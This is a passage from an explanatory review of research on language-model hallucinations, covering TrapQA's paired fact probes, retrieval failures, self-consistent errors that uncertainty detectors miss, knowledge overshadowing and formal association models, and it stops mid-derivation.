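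Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested whether models were building a coherent picture of one person. They told models that Henry likes koalas and then asked for Michael's favorite food. All nine models still had leak rates above 50%, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. Leakage therefore does not require a model to connect the concept with the person in the question. Models may still treat the first sentence as relevant to the second, since people rarely put two unrelated sentences together.

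Chen and colleagues then used concepts with gender stereotypes. They told the models, for example, that someone had walked past a cosmetics store, and asked for the person's likely gender. With concepts associated with women, the share of answers naming a woman rose from 14.2% in the control prompts to 34.8%. Across all the concepts, walking past had 73% as much effect as taking part, such as by shopping in the store. This is harder to defend as a reasonable guess about what the writer meant, because walking past a shop gives no information about a person's gender.

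## Hallucination when the model knows the facts

Suppose a model has to choose whether Albert Einstein or Edward Witten fits the description "a theoretical physicist who never won the Nobel Prize". If it chooses Einstein, it may not know that he won the prize, or it may know this and choose him anyway. Both errors are hallucinations, but the first comes from missing knowledge and the second may come from a shortcut.

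A paired test can help separate missing knowledge from a failure to use it. Researchers ask the hard question, then ask separately for the decisive fact, which here is whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics. If a model that chose Einstein gets this fact wrong, it probably lacked the knowledge, but if it gets the fact right, it had the knowledge and did not use it.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test of this kind. It used trivia questions that small open models had shown they knew by consistently answering them correctly. When each question came after a short introduction, such as a message from a child who wants help with a school project, the models got some of the questions wrong. The introduction does not point to any wrong answer, however, so these errors are not evidence of shortcuts. TrapQA, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues,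 adds a plausible competing answer.

### How Hu and colleagues built Scientist QA

Scientist QA, the larger part of TrapQA, has 2,925 questions like the one about Einstein and Witten. Hu and colleagues collected profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, listing attributes such as their fields, awards and education. They removed the names, turned each profile into a vector and looked for pairs with similar vectors. If v(A) and v(B) are the vectors of two scientists and n is the number of attributes in the shorter profile, the score of the pair is

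s = cos(v(A), v(B)) · n / (n + 7).

The cosine measures how similar the vectors are. The second factor lowers the score when a profile has few attributes, since two nearly empty profiles can look alike by chance. The 7 is the median number of attributes.

Gemini then wrote a question for each of the 2,958 highest-scoring pairs. Each question had to describe a person in terms that broadly fit both scientists, then add one fact that ruled out exactly one of them. After checks with ChatGPT and a final proofreading, Hu and colleagues removed 33 faulty questions.

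The description in the example is of a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The last detail rules out Einstein, so the answer is Witten. The prompt contains only the two names and the question, and the model cannot search the web. In separate conversations, the model answers two yes-or-no questions, called probes, about the decisive fact: did Einstein receive the prize, and did Witten? The correct answer is always yes to one probe and no to the other.

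### Errors on questions with both probes right

Hu and colleagues tested four models, each with less and with more reasoning before the answer. All four now have successors. The table gives the results with less reasoning, as percentages. These include the lowest error rate of the eight settings (2.50%) and the highest (37.23%).

| Model | Errors, all questions | Questions with both probes right | Errors on those questions | Errors on the other questions | Share of all errors made with both probes right |
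|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.50 | 97.13 | 2.01 | 19.05 | 78.08 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.76 | 85.54 | 7.91 | 34.52 | 57.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.90 | 76.34 | 18.99 | 39.74 | 60.66 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.23 | 59.52 | 34.46 | 41.30 | 55.10 |

Claude answered both probes correctly on 2,233 of the 2,925 questions (76.34%), but still chose the wrong scientist on 424 of them (18.99%). Those 424 made up 60.66% of its 699 errors. In another 266 errors it answered one probe correctly, and in the remaining nine it answered both incorrectly.

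Having the facts helped, since Claude's error rate was about twice as high on the other questions. But the share in the last column is a poor way to compare models because it tends to rise with how much a model knows. Gemini made only 57 errors of this kind, yet it has the highest share, mainly because it answered both probes correctly on almost every question.

All eight settings missed the same ten questions, an overlap that would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Five of the ten depend on where a scientist studied and three on an award. Hu and colleagues read the overlap as a sign that different models have learned the same associations. The answer key could also be wrong, for example if a profile leaves out a degree. Such mistakes should have little effect on the 424 errors, though, because they would usually also make a correct answer to a probe look wrong.

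GPT-5.2 also answered 1,500 similar questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, and was wrong on 11.4% of them. Hu and colleagues do not report how many of these errors occurred on questions where the model got both probes right. At least 12 of the building errors must have been of this kind, since the model made 87 errors on buildings and lacked one or both facts on only 75 questions. For athletes and musicians, missing knowledge could account for every error.

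### Could the models have guessed the probes?

A model that knows nothing about either scientist has a 25% chance of getting both probes right by guessing. If it knows one fact and guesses the other, the chance is 50%. Some of Claude's 424 errors may therefore be on questions where it didn't know a fact but guessed it correctly on the probe.

The published counts allow a rough correction for lucky guesses. If a model has a 50% chance of guessing right whenever it does not know the answer to a probe, lucky guesses are as common as wrong ones, so the wrong answers can be used to estimate how many right answers were luck. Claude got exactly one probe wrong in 266 of its errors and both wrong in 9, so it would have got both right partly by luck in 266 − 9 = 257 errors. That leaves 167 errors in which it knew both facts, or about 24% of all its errors instead of 60.66%. The same calculation gives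 about 14% for DeepSeek, 22% for GPT-5.2 and 56% for Gemini.

This correction is probably too strict. The model knows that one of the two scientists is the answer, so either fact alone is enough to choose correctly. Under the coin-flip assumption, Claude would have known at least one of the two facts in about 95% of its errors.

Claude also did not guess yes and no equally often. When it got exactly one probe right, it had answered no to both in 73% of cases. If a model says no whenever it is unsure, it can get both probes right only by knowing which of the two scientists has the award or degree, which is enough to answer the main question. The published 60.66% would then need no correction. One answer per probe can't settle whether random guessing or defaulting to no is closer to the truth, but asking for each fact several times in different words would help.

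Gemini helped write the questions, but this is a smaller problem. A model may find its own descriptions easier to interpret, so Gemini's low error rate is weak evidence that it is better than the others, and Hu and colleagues warn against ranking it. Claude, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek made errors on questions where they had answered both probes correctly, and those errors do not depend on Gemini's ranking.

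### Stored facts that a model cannot retrieve

A model can also fail because it has stored a fact but can't retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often this happens with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage that leads up to the fact and checked whether it could supply the missing name or date. To test whether it could retrieve the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the fact in the direction of the original text, such as where Oasis played its first show, and two in reverse, such as which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club. The model answered each question eight times, and it counted as able to retrieve the fact only if more than half of its gradable answers to every question were right.

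GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without written reasoning, they could not retrieve roughly a quarter to a third of them, and with reasoning they still failed on 11% to 12%. Failed retrieval, rather than missing knowledge, explained more than 70% of the facts that GPT-5.2 did not know by this test. The passages may have helped the models guess some answers, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess.

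A model can fail to retrieve a fact without a competing association, and may then produce nothing useful or a weak guess. Failed retrieval could also explain some TrapQA errors, because recognizing a fact is easier than producing it. When GPT-5 had to produce the answer, it scored 74% on reverse questions and 82.9% on direct ones, but Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions were no harder for models when the answer appeared among several options. TrapQA's probes are closer to this multiple-choice format, because the model is given the fact and only has to judge whether it is true.

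This explanation fits Scientist QA only partly. The main question already contains both names and the decisive attribute, so the model has nearly the same cues as in the probes. But it doesn't get a separate turn for each fact. It has to check two people against a condition, often a negative one, and compare the results before it names anyone. A model could fail because the task has several steps, even if no association biased it toward the wrong scientist.

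Hu and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioral and say that they could not see the models' training data or how the models reached their answers. Their results show that models often give answers that conflict with facts they state correctly elsewhere. Their explanation, that a strong association causes the conflict, is an interpretation, which they also express as a mathematical model of competing associations.

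### Fame does not explain the errors

One simple association would be a preference for famous names, which should lead models to make more errors when the wrong scientist is the more famous of the two. Hu and colleagues gave each scientist a fame score by averaging three normalized measures of the scientist's Wikipedia page: its length, its views from 2020 to 2025 and its number of external links. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61.30% of the questions.

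In all eight settings, the models made fewer errors on questions where the wrong scientist was more famous. With less reasoning, Claude's error rate was 17.40% on those questions and 34.19% on the rest. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 9.48% and 15.37%.

These figures could still hide a weak preference for fame. Models retrieve facts about well-known subjects more easily, so they may find it easier to rule out a famous scientist. Calderon and colleagues found that, without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro could retrieve 84.6% of its stored facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

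A better check uses the questions on which a model got exactly one probe right. Its probe answers then imply either that both scientists fit or that neither does, so they give it no basis for choosing. If it preferred famous names, it should choose the more famous scientist in most of these cases. The models did so in at most half of these cases in every setting, and Claude with less reasoning did so in 44.68%.

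Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is a more specific association, between a particular scientist and an award, institution or role. The results are compatible with this, but they do not measure how strong those associations are. A direct test would compare questions in which the wrong scientist often appears in text alongside the described attributes with questions in which that pairing is rare.

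### Five hundred everyday questions

The other part of TrapQA has 500 questions about everyday choices, similar to the one about the car wash. Hu and colleagues started from a large collection of people's word associations and used GPT to write situations in which the obvious action breaks a condition. In one, a tester is waiting at an inspection pad to pull a trailer's breakaway switch and check its brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. In another, the payroll office scans receipts, but a toll agency needs the original for a refund, so the user should give payroll a copy.

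DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning chose wrongly on 182 questions (36.4%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 81 (16.2%), GPT-5.2 on 44 (8.8%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 18 (3.6%). On 211 questions, at least one of the four models chose wrongly. Some types of situation were much harder than others. The share of questions that at least one model got wrong was 59.0% for testing a piece of equipment, but only 12.1% for scanning an attached label.

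Missing biographical facts can't explain these errors, because the prompt contains the condition or enough information to work it out. But this part of TrapQA has no probes, so it is unclear whether a model whose answer left the trailer behind had learned that a breakaway switch is part of the trailer. Hu and colleagues also report no human scores and do not compare each situation with a version that lacks the condition, as CORE-100 does. GPT wrote these questions and Claude proofread them, which may have affected those two models' scores.

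### Why these errors are hard to detect

Many methods detect hallucinations by measuring a model's uncertainty. Semantic entropy, for example, requires asking a model the same question several times and grouping the answers by meaning. If the answers spread over many groups, the entropy is high, which is taken as a sign of hallucination. This works when a model that lacks a fact invents a different answer each time, but not when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

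Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the method tends to rate right answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

Hu and colleagues tested methods for detecting hallucinations in the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to Scientist QA. Semantic entropy scored 0.528, and two other methods based on uncertainty scored 0.552 and 0.580. Three methods that use the model's internal states to detect errors did slightly better, scoring 0.569 to 0.657. A program that checked the answers against both scientists' profiles scored 0.987, but the other methods did not have access to those profiles.

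Hu and colleagues explain the low scores by the model often being confident when it is wrong. This does not seem specific to errors on known facts, because the uncertainty methods did no better on the full set, which also includes questions where the model lacked a fact. On the questions with known facts, semantic entropy scored 0.518 and the other two methods scored 0.560 and 0.593, all close to their results on the full set. The format may be part of the reason, since a small model that tends to pick the first of two names would repeat its choice every time, whether or not it knew anything about the scientists.

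The larger models' stated confidence was somewhat more useful. With less reasoning, Gemini's confidence averaged 97 out of 100 when it was right and 76 when it was wrong. Claude averaged 72 and 62, GPT-5.2 averaged 91 and 84, and DeepSeek averaged 85 in both cases.

Consistent errors also occur on ordinary questions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked open models questions about science and trivia. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. Semantic entropy scored 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Much of that difference follows from the definition, because semantic entropy measures variation in meaning and self-consistent errors have none. But methods that do not use repeated answers also did worse on self-consistent errors. For example, a classifier trained on the model's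 internal states scored 0.75 to 0.86 on them and 0.86 to 0.96 on the others.

Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so a larger share of the errors that remain are hard to detect. A second model can help find them. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues had a second model read each answer, trained a classifier on that model's internal states, and combined its output with the original classifier's. This raised the range of scores for self-consistent errors to 0.81–0.93. A second model would not help with the ten TrapQA questions that every model missed.

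A model can also make confident errors when it knows the answer. In the experiment with the child's message, Simhi and colleagues chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above it. These errors tended to fall on the same questions when the introduction was instead about two students preparing for a test, so random variation is unlikely to explain them.

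### Planting an association to test detection

None of these detection experiments controls the strength of the association. To vary it, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. At ρ = 0 the surname carries no information about an attribute, and at ρ = 0.9 it nearly always predicts it.

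They trained small models on texts about 10,000 of these people. For the detection test, they changed the middle names of 2,000 of them to create new people the models had never read about, and asked for the birthplaces of both groups. Any birthplace a model gave for a new person was a hallucination, which a good detector should have distinguished from a remembered answer. Some detectors did this well when ρ was 0, but nearly all got much worse as ρ rose. The models increasingly gave new people the birthplace that matched their surname. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as ρ rose.

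At ρ = 0.9, a surname predicts a birthplace very well, so high confidence in a guess based on it is reasonable for anyone who fits the pattern. Confidence therefore can't show a detector whether the model is recalling a fact about the person or inferring it from the name. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified learning problem with labels of +1 and −1. When a cue predicts the label 99% of the time, the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A model that has learned the pattern well outputs values close to 0.98 even for cases it has never seen, so its guesses pass any fixed threshold below that. The proof covers a type of regression that approximates very wide neural networks, not the language models people use.

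In this experiment the model has no stored fact about the new person, so it answers from the association. TrapQA's paired test would classify such an error as missing knowledge. An error can therefore come from both missing knowledge and a shortcut, and a model that fails the probe may still have relied on an association.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in real models, including GPT-5, with a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA. They estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia. If Q is the set of articles that mention the entities in a question, and A is the set that mention those in the model's answer, the overlap is

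J = |Q ∩ A| / |Q ∪ A|.

When the overlap was higher, models expressed more confidence and repeated the same answer more often. In two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector also did worse, and most were barely better than chance on the 20% of questions with the highest overlap. As with the similarity scores in EUREQA, familiarity could explain part of this, so the results from real data are less conclusive than those from invented people.

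One question asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but a model named the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The overlap between "computer scientist" and the ACM is 0.0785, about eight times the overlap with the academy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the association between her profession and the ACM overrode the fact about her. They think the model had probably read the fact, since it is on Wikipedia, but they did not test this with a separate question. TrapQA includes such a question but does not measure the strength of associations. A study that did both could show whether models that know the fact fail more often when the competing association is stronger.

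### Hallucinations without a competing fact

TrapQA always offers two real scientists, one of whom is correct, and gives the model no option to say that it doesn't know. Hu and colleagues therefore exclude cases where a model invents an open-ended answer because it lacks knowledge, and cases where it fails to decline or express doubt. For example, a model asked for the biography of a person it has learned nothing about might list degrees and awards. An association may determine which university appears in the list, as the surnames did in the experiment with invented people, but it does not explain why the model answered at all.

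According to *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), a model may lack a fact because it is rare in training data, concerns an event that happened after training ended, or comes from material that developers could not legally use. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) adds the case where a user supplies a document and asks for a value that it does not contain, and the model makes one up. Making better use of stored facts would not help in these cases, because the model has not stored the fact it needs.

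## Associations in the training data

Hu and colleagues suspect that frequent associations in the training text cause many of the errors on TrapQA, but they could not see that text. Other researchers have studied models with public training data or have trained models on text they wrote themselves.

### How predicting the next word creates associations

In training, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. If it gives the actual next token probability p, its loss on that prediction is −log p, which is large when p is small. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss.

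Suppose that 100 training sentences mention special relativity and then name a physicist, who is Einstein in 90 of them. Imagine a model that uses only the words "special relativity" and gives Einstein a probability of p. If all other physicists count as one alternative, its average loss is

−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.9. Training therefore moves the probability toward the frequency in the text. The model could lower its loss further by using other words in the sentence, such as "not", so training rewards the intended reasoning path too. But the model can learn this only from sentences in which those words change the answer, and there may be few of them.

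A large language model can't memorize every sentence in its training data, because it has far fewer weights than there are tokens. The open model OLMo-7B, for example, has about seven billion weights, while its public training corpus, Dolma, has about three trillion tokens. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* that a model must therefore often rely on only part of a prompt, and that it makes mistakes when that part leaves out something important.

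Sun and colleagues also derive a limit on how strongly training can adjust the link between a phrase and a particular next token. The derivation uses a simplified network. For given weights, the limit is proportional to

f · |p − q|,

where f is the share of training examples that contain the phrase, p is the average probability the model gives the token when the phrase is present, and q is how often the token actually comes next in those examples. If a phrase occurs in one example in 1,000 and the model's probability is off by 0.1, this product is 0.0001. If a phrase occurs in one example in a million and the probability is off by 0.9, the product is 0.0000009, about 110 times smaller. So a model can be badly wrong about a rare phrase and still receive little correction.

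Sun and colleagues conclude that frequent phrases get stronger learning signals than rare ones. However, the formula gives only an upper limit on the signal. It shows that rare phrases must get weak signals, but frequent phrases could get weak signals too. The formula also describes only averages, so a model could match the overall frequency of "Einstein" after "special relativity" and still adjust its prediction whenever the word "not" appears.

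### What would show that frequency causes errors

If a model's training data are public, researchers can count how often a cue and a wrong answer appear together and compare the counts with the model's errors. A correlation would not prove that frequency causes the errors, because familiarity could affect the result, as with the similarity scores in EUREQA.

Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the training data themselves and changing only the frequencies, as Wang and colleagues did with surnames and birthplaces. Any difference in errors must then come from the difference in frequency. But such datasets are small and artificial, so the size of the effect may be different in models trained on ordinary text.

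McKenna and colleagues asked models whether a statement was true. The answers show what a model seems to remember, but they can't replace a count of how often the statement occurred in the training data.

### Conditions that overshadow each other

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, studied questions with two conditions, such as "female" and "AI scientist". They say one condition overshadows another if removing the overshadowed one would barely change the model's answer. They asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, and its answers included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They also asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, and it named Einstein.

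The researchers then counted mentions in Dolma. In all five cases they report, another combination of conditions appeared more often than the one in the question. The ratio was about 22 to 1 for a question about male nurses, but only 1.6 to 1 for the question about Einstein.

Five failures cannot establish that frequency was the cause. Zhang and colleagues do not compare them with questions where the two combinations are equally common, and OLMo might have failed on those too. The counts also look unreliable. For the question about female AI scientists, they found 431 mentions of one combination and none of the other. Three trillion tokens very likely contain some mention of a female AI scientist, so the search probably missed many ways of describing one.

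Their controlled experiments are stronger evidence. They fine-tuned existing models, which means giving them further training on a smaller set of texts. The texts contained invented facts, so the models could not already know the answers. In one set, for example, five statements about different events all have the location Dubai, and one statement about another event has the location Istanbul. If the model answers "Dubai" when asked about the sixth event, it has given the common answer to the rare question. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the relative hallucination rate,

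R = (share of rare questions that get the common answer) / (share of common questions that get the common answer).

A model that gives the common answer to 80% of the common questions and 40% of the rare ones has a rate of 50%. The table shows the rate, in percent, for questions about the time and place of events when the common statements outnumber the rare ones by 10 to 1 and by 100 to 1.

| Model | Time, 10 to 1 | Time, 100 to 1 | Place, 10 to 1 | Place, 100 to 1 |
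|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.7 | 70.5 | 51.2 | 74.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.6 | 59.4 | 49.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-J-6B | 24.0 | 45.9 | 28.8 | 76.0 |
| Phi-2 (2.8 billion weights) | 23.1 | 50.1 | 32.6 | 67.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 16.5 | 26.3 | 30.4 | 60.0 |

Every model made more of these errors at the higher ratio. Llama-2-7B's error rate was even higher on questions with a negation, such as "Who is not a renowned physicist?", and rose from 72.7% at 10:1 to 83.0% at 100:1. In these pairs, only the word "not" indicates that the answer should be a different name.

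*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, describes the datasets in more detail. Each group of statements has one rare statement, with 100 common ones at a ratio of 100 to 1 and two at 2 to 1, so the model sees the rare statement equally often in each pass through the data, whatever the ratio. This suggests that the common statements compete with the rare one, and that the errors do not come only from the model having fewer chances to learn it.

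A wrong answer in this experiment could still mean either that the rare fact is overshadowed or that the model never learned it, because the experiment, unlike TrapQA, has no separate question about the fact. A model that never learned where the sixth event took place would have good reason to guess Dubai, where nearly every event in its group was held.

### A formula for the error rate

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed that the relative hallucination rate rises with the logarithm of three quantities:

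R(P) = α log(P / P₀)

R(L) = β log(L / L₀)

R(S) = γ log(S / S₀)

P is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones, and S is the size of the model. L is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare question from the common ones. For example, the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words. If only "singer" distinguishes it from prompts about politicians, L is 7. A model completed this prompt with the name of a politician, "Kim Jong Un". The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to their results, including P₀, the ratio at which the predicted rate is zero.

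According to the first formula, every doubling of P adds the same amount to the error rate, so a rise from 5 to 10 has the same effect as a rise from 50 to 100. Each formula describes the effect of changing one quantity while the other two stay fixed. The formulas therefore do not give the combined effect of, say, a longer prompt and a larger model.

The 2024 results can be used to roughly check the first formula. On questions about place, a straight line drawn on a logarithmic scale through Llama-2-7B's rates at 10 to 1 and 100 to 1 comes within about one point of its rates at 25 to 1 (59.4%) and 50 to 1 (67.8%). On questions about time, the rates at those two ratios are four to five points below the line. The formula is a fair approximation in this range, but it must eventually fail because a logarithm grows without limit and a rate cannot exceed 100%. With texts made of random tokens,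 Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B reached 100% by a ratio of 100 to 1.

The evidence on model size is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that larger models make more of these errors, and the table above broadly fits that claim. But those models also differ in design and training data, so the Pythia models, which belong to one family, are a better comparison. Their average rates on random tokens in 2024, from the smallest model (160 million weights) to the largest (2.8 billion), were 77.3%, 78.7%, 78.4%, 78.4% and 82.1%. At 100 to 1, the largest model had a lower rate than the smallest (92.7% against 95.8%). Phi-2, which is the same size as the largest Pythia model, averaged 88.7%, so model family made at least as much difference as a seventeenfold increase in size.

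Zhang and colleagues also used formulas fitted to artificial data to predict error rates after fine-tuning on natural language. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate, so a prediction for a true rate of 50% would typically miss by about four percentage points. How demanding this test was depends on how they trained the models on artificial data, which the paper describes inconsistently. The main text describes training from scratch on 19.6 million tokens, a table gives 1.96 million, and an appendix describes fine-tuning existing models. If both sets of results come from fine-tuning the same models, the test does not show that the formulas can predict the results of a new kind of training.

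The agreement also depends on the set-up. In the 2024 experiments, Llama-2-7B's error rate at a ratio of 10 to 1 was 78.5% on random tokens and 51.2% on questions about place. A formula fitted to the random tokens would overestimate the rate on those questions by about half.

GPT-4o's training data are not public, so the researchers could change only the length of the prompt. In a short question, they put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box and asked how likely it was to be alive when someone opened the box. The model correctly answered 0%. When they described the box and its contents at length, it answered 50%, the usual answer for a cat that was alive at the start. The familiar puzzle clearly overrode the word "dead", but length may not have been the cause, because the longer prompt also resembled the original puzzle more closely, with its radioactive material and sealed box. Adding the same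 amount of unrelated text to the short question would help separate the effect of length from that of resemblance.

### Why a common pattern might spread

Zhang and colleagues explain overshadowing as overgeneralization, in which a model applies a common pattern to cases it does not fit. In 2024 they measured how closely the weight adjustments from different training examples agreed, which they treat as a sign of generalization. Error rates were higher when agreement was higher, and they also rose with more weight decay, a technique that keeps weights small and usually helps a model generalize.

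The group supports this explanation with a mathematical limit on how badly a model will do on new examples of the common kind. One term in the limit is

√(log(1/δ) / 2m),

where m is the number of common examples and δ is the probability that the limit fails to hold. Raising m from 10 to 100 makes this term about 3.2 times smaller. The limit applies only to the common examples, however. A model could learn a common pattern very well and also learn its exceptions, so the mathematics does not show that better performance on one comes at the expense of the other. The controlled experiments are the evidence for that.

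Others had already suspected that frequent combinations cause errors. The 2025 paper cites earlier work suggesting that models can become trapped in common patterns, including Kang and Choi's *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2023).

### Associations between parts of a prompt and an answer

Any combination of words in a prompt might trigger a wrong answer, even if the words are not next to each other. Sun and colleagues call such a combination a subsequence, meaning any set of tokens from the text in their original order. In one of their examples, the prompt says that a successful singer was born in New York, and OLMo-7B has to complete a name that starts with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model writes "Elton John", who was not born there. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely because he composed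 songs for that film, although the added sentence gives no reason to choose him.

Sun and colleagues define the association between a subsequence s in the prompt and a subsequence o in the output as

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o appears, given that s is in the prompt) / P(o appears) ].

If a name appears in 1% of all outputs but in 20% of outputs when the prompt contains a certain phrase, Ψ is log 20, or about 3.0. A value of zero means the phrase makes no difference to how often the name appears.

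If the subsequences in a prompt occur independently, their associations add up:

log P(o appears, given the prompt) = Σ Ψ(o, s) + log P(o appears), summed over every s in the prompt.

For example, if one phrase makes a name four times as likely and another makes it five times as likely, the two together make it 20 times as likely. If the right and wrong answers are equally common overall, the model tends to give the wrong one when the phrases together raise its likelihood more than that of the right one.

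The assumption that subsequences occur independently cannot be strictly true, because a prompt that contains "special relativity" always contains "relativity". Sun and colleagues offer the sum as an intuitive account of hallucination rather than a rigorous proof.

Sun and colleagues' account also covers much more than shortcuts. If no part of the prompt is strongly associated with any answer, the sums for the different answers are close together and the model picks one by chance. This is how they explain errors about very rare facts. They use the word "association" instead of "shortcut" to include weak links. Evidence for their account is therefore not evidence that strong, misleading associations cause most hallucinations.

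### Tracing an error to part of a prompt

To find which part of a prompt triggered a wrong answer, Sun and colleagues make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, such as "born" with "died" or "Raymond" with "Robert". They run the model on the variants and record, for each original token, how often the model repeats the wrong answer when that token is kept.

The search keeps the 20 best single tokens, tries adding each of the other tokens from the prompt to them, and keeps the 20 best pairs. It builds longer combinations the same way. The number of combinations doubles with every extra token, so testing all of them would be impossible for a prompt of ordinary length. Because the search tests only some of them, it may miss the best one.

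In one case, GPT-4o was asked to summarize a research paper from its link alone, but it described the paper that introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks. Researchers traced the error to fragments of the link, including the first digits of the requested paper's number, which indicate its date. The Adam paper is from the same year. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when the researchers kept these fragments and replaced the rest of the prompt with random tokens or a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

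Sun and colleagues tested the method on errors from HALoGEN, a benchmark that includes biographies, scientific references and code. They kept half of the original tokens, filled in the rest in four different ways, and measured how often the model gave the same wrong answer. A Llama model with 70 billion weights repeated the error 46.5% of the time with the tokens their method selected, and 19.8% of the time with those selected by the best standard method for finding influential tokens. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%.

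Changing the rest of the prompt is a good way to test a trigger, because an answer that keeps recurring is unlikely to depend on the words that changed. But some answers would recur even without the trigger. On one set of numerical questions, even the standard methods reproduced the wrong answer in 54% to 58% of cases with the Llama model, perhaps because few answers were possible. Ψ corrects for common answers by dividing by how often they appear overall, but these percentages do not. Repeating the test with randomly chosen tokens would show how much of each percentage is due to chance.

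Sun and colleagues then looked for the triggers in Dolma, using OLMo-7B. For each trigger and wrong answer, they calculated

(documents with the trigger and the wrong answer) / (documents with the trigger),

and compared it with how often the wrong answer had returned in their test. The correlation was 0.72. Variation in the training data could therefore account for about half of the variation between triggers (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

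This is better evidence than the five counts from 2024 because it covers many errors and uses a systematic search. Common answers could still explain part of the correlation, because a frequent number or name will appear in many documents and many outputs, whatever the trigger. The correlation also pools several kinds of questions, so differences between, say, numerical questions and biographies could contribute to it.

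### TrapQA's model of keys and tasks

Hu and colleagues model the competition between associations mathematically, with two hidden steps, a key and a task. The key is a feature of the prompt that suggests what the question is about, and the task is the problem the language model then works on. In the car wash question, the key "50 meters" suggests the task of choosing transport by distance, while "car wash" suggests getting the car there.

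If z is the prompt, k a key, t a task and y an answer, the probability of the answer is

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) · P(y | z, k, t), summed over all keys and tasks.

Suppose the path through distance has a probability of 0.8 and leads to "walk" 95% of the time. The path through the car wash has a probability of 0.2 and leads to "walk" 5% of the time. The total probability of "walk" is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77.

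Before the prompt has any effect, each path has a prior probability based on its frequency in the training data:

π(k, t) = π(k) · π(t | k).

Here π(k) is the share of all key occurrences that are k, and π(t | k) is the share of k's occurrences that go with task t. A path can therefore be common because its key is common or because its key usually goes with its task. Hu and colleagues use the first explanation for the car wash error and the second for why a model might answer "Einstein" when the question rules him out. Keys and tasks are abstractions that Hu and colleagues do not identify inside any actual model.

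### The two theorems

The first theorem compares a shortcut path, which leads to the wrong answer yₛ, with the intended path, which leads to the right answer yᵣ. Let πₛ and πᵣ be the prior probabilities of the two paths, and let aₛ and aᵣ be the probabilities that each path produces its own answer. Then

P(yₛ | z) / P(yᵣ | z) ≳ (πₛ / πᵣ) · (aₛ / aᵣ) ≳ 1,

where ≳ means "greater than or approximately equal to". In words, if the shortcut was more frequent in training and is at least as reliable in producing its answer, the model will tend to prefer the wrong answer.

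The proof assumes that only these two paths matter and that each almost never produces the other's answer. It also assumes that the prompt does not change the relative odds of the two keys or the two tasks. The ratio of the paths' probabilities given the prompt then equals the ratio of their priors, and multiplying it by aₛ/aᵣ gives the ratio of the answers' probabilities.

In their proof, Hu and colleagues leave out a factor that compares how often the two tasks occur with each key, arguing that it is bounded and does not depend on the prompt. But the factor can be far from 1. If the two tasks together account for 10% of the intended key's occurrences and all of the shortcut key's occurrences, the factor is 0.1, and the shortcut's odds are a tenth of what the formula gives.

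The second theorem concerns the size of the resulting error. Hu and colleagues compare the model with an ideal predictor, which gives each answer the probability Q(y | z). The loss ℓ is half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q over all answers. It is 0 if the two agree completely and 1 if they never give the same answer. Let

g = P(yₛ | z) − P(yᵣ | z) and d = Q(yᵣ | z) − Q(yₛ | z).

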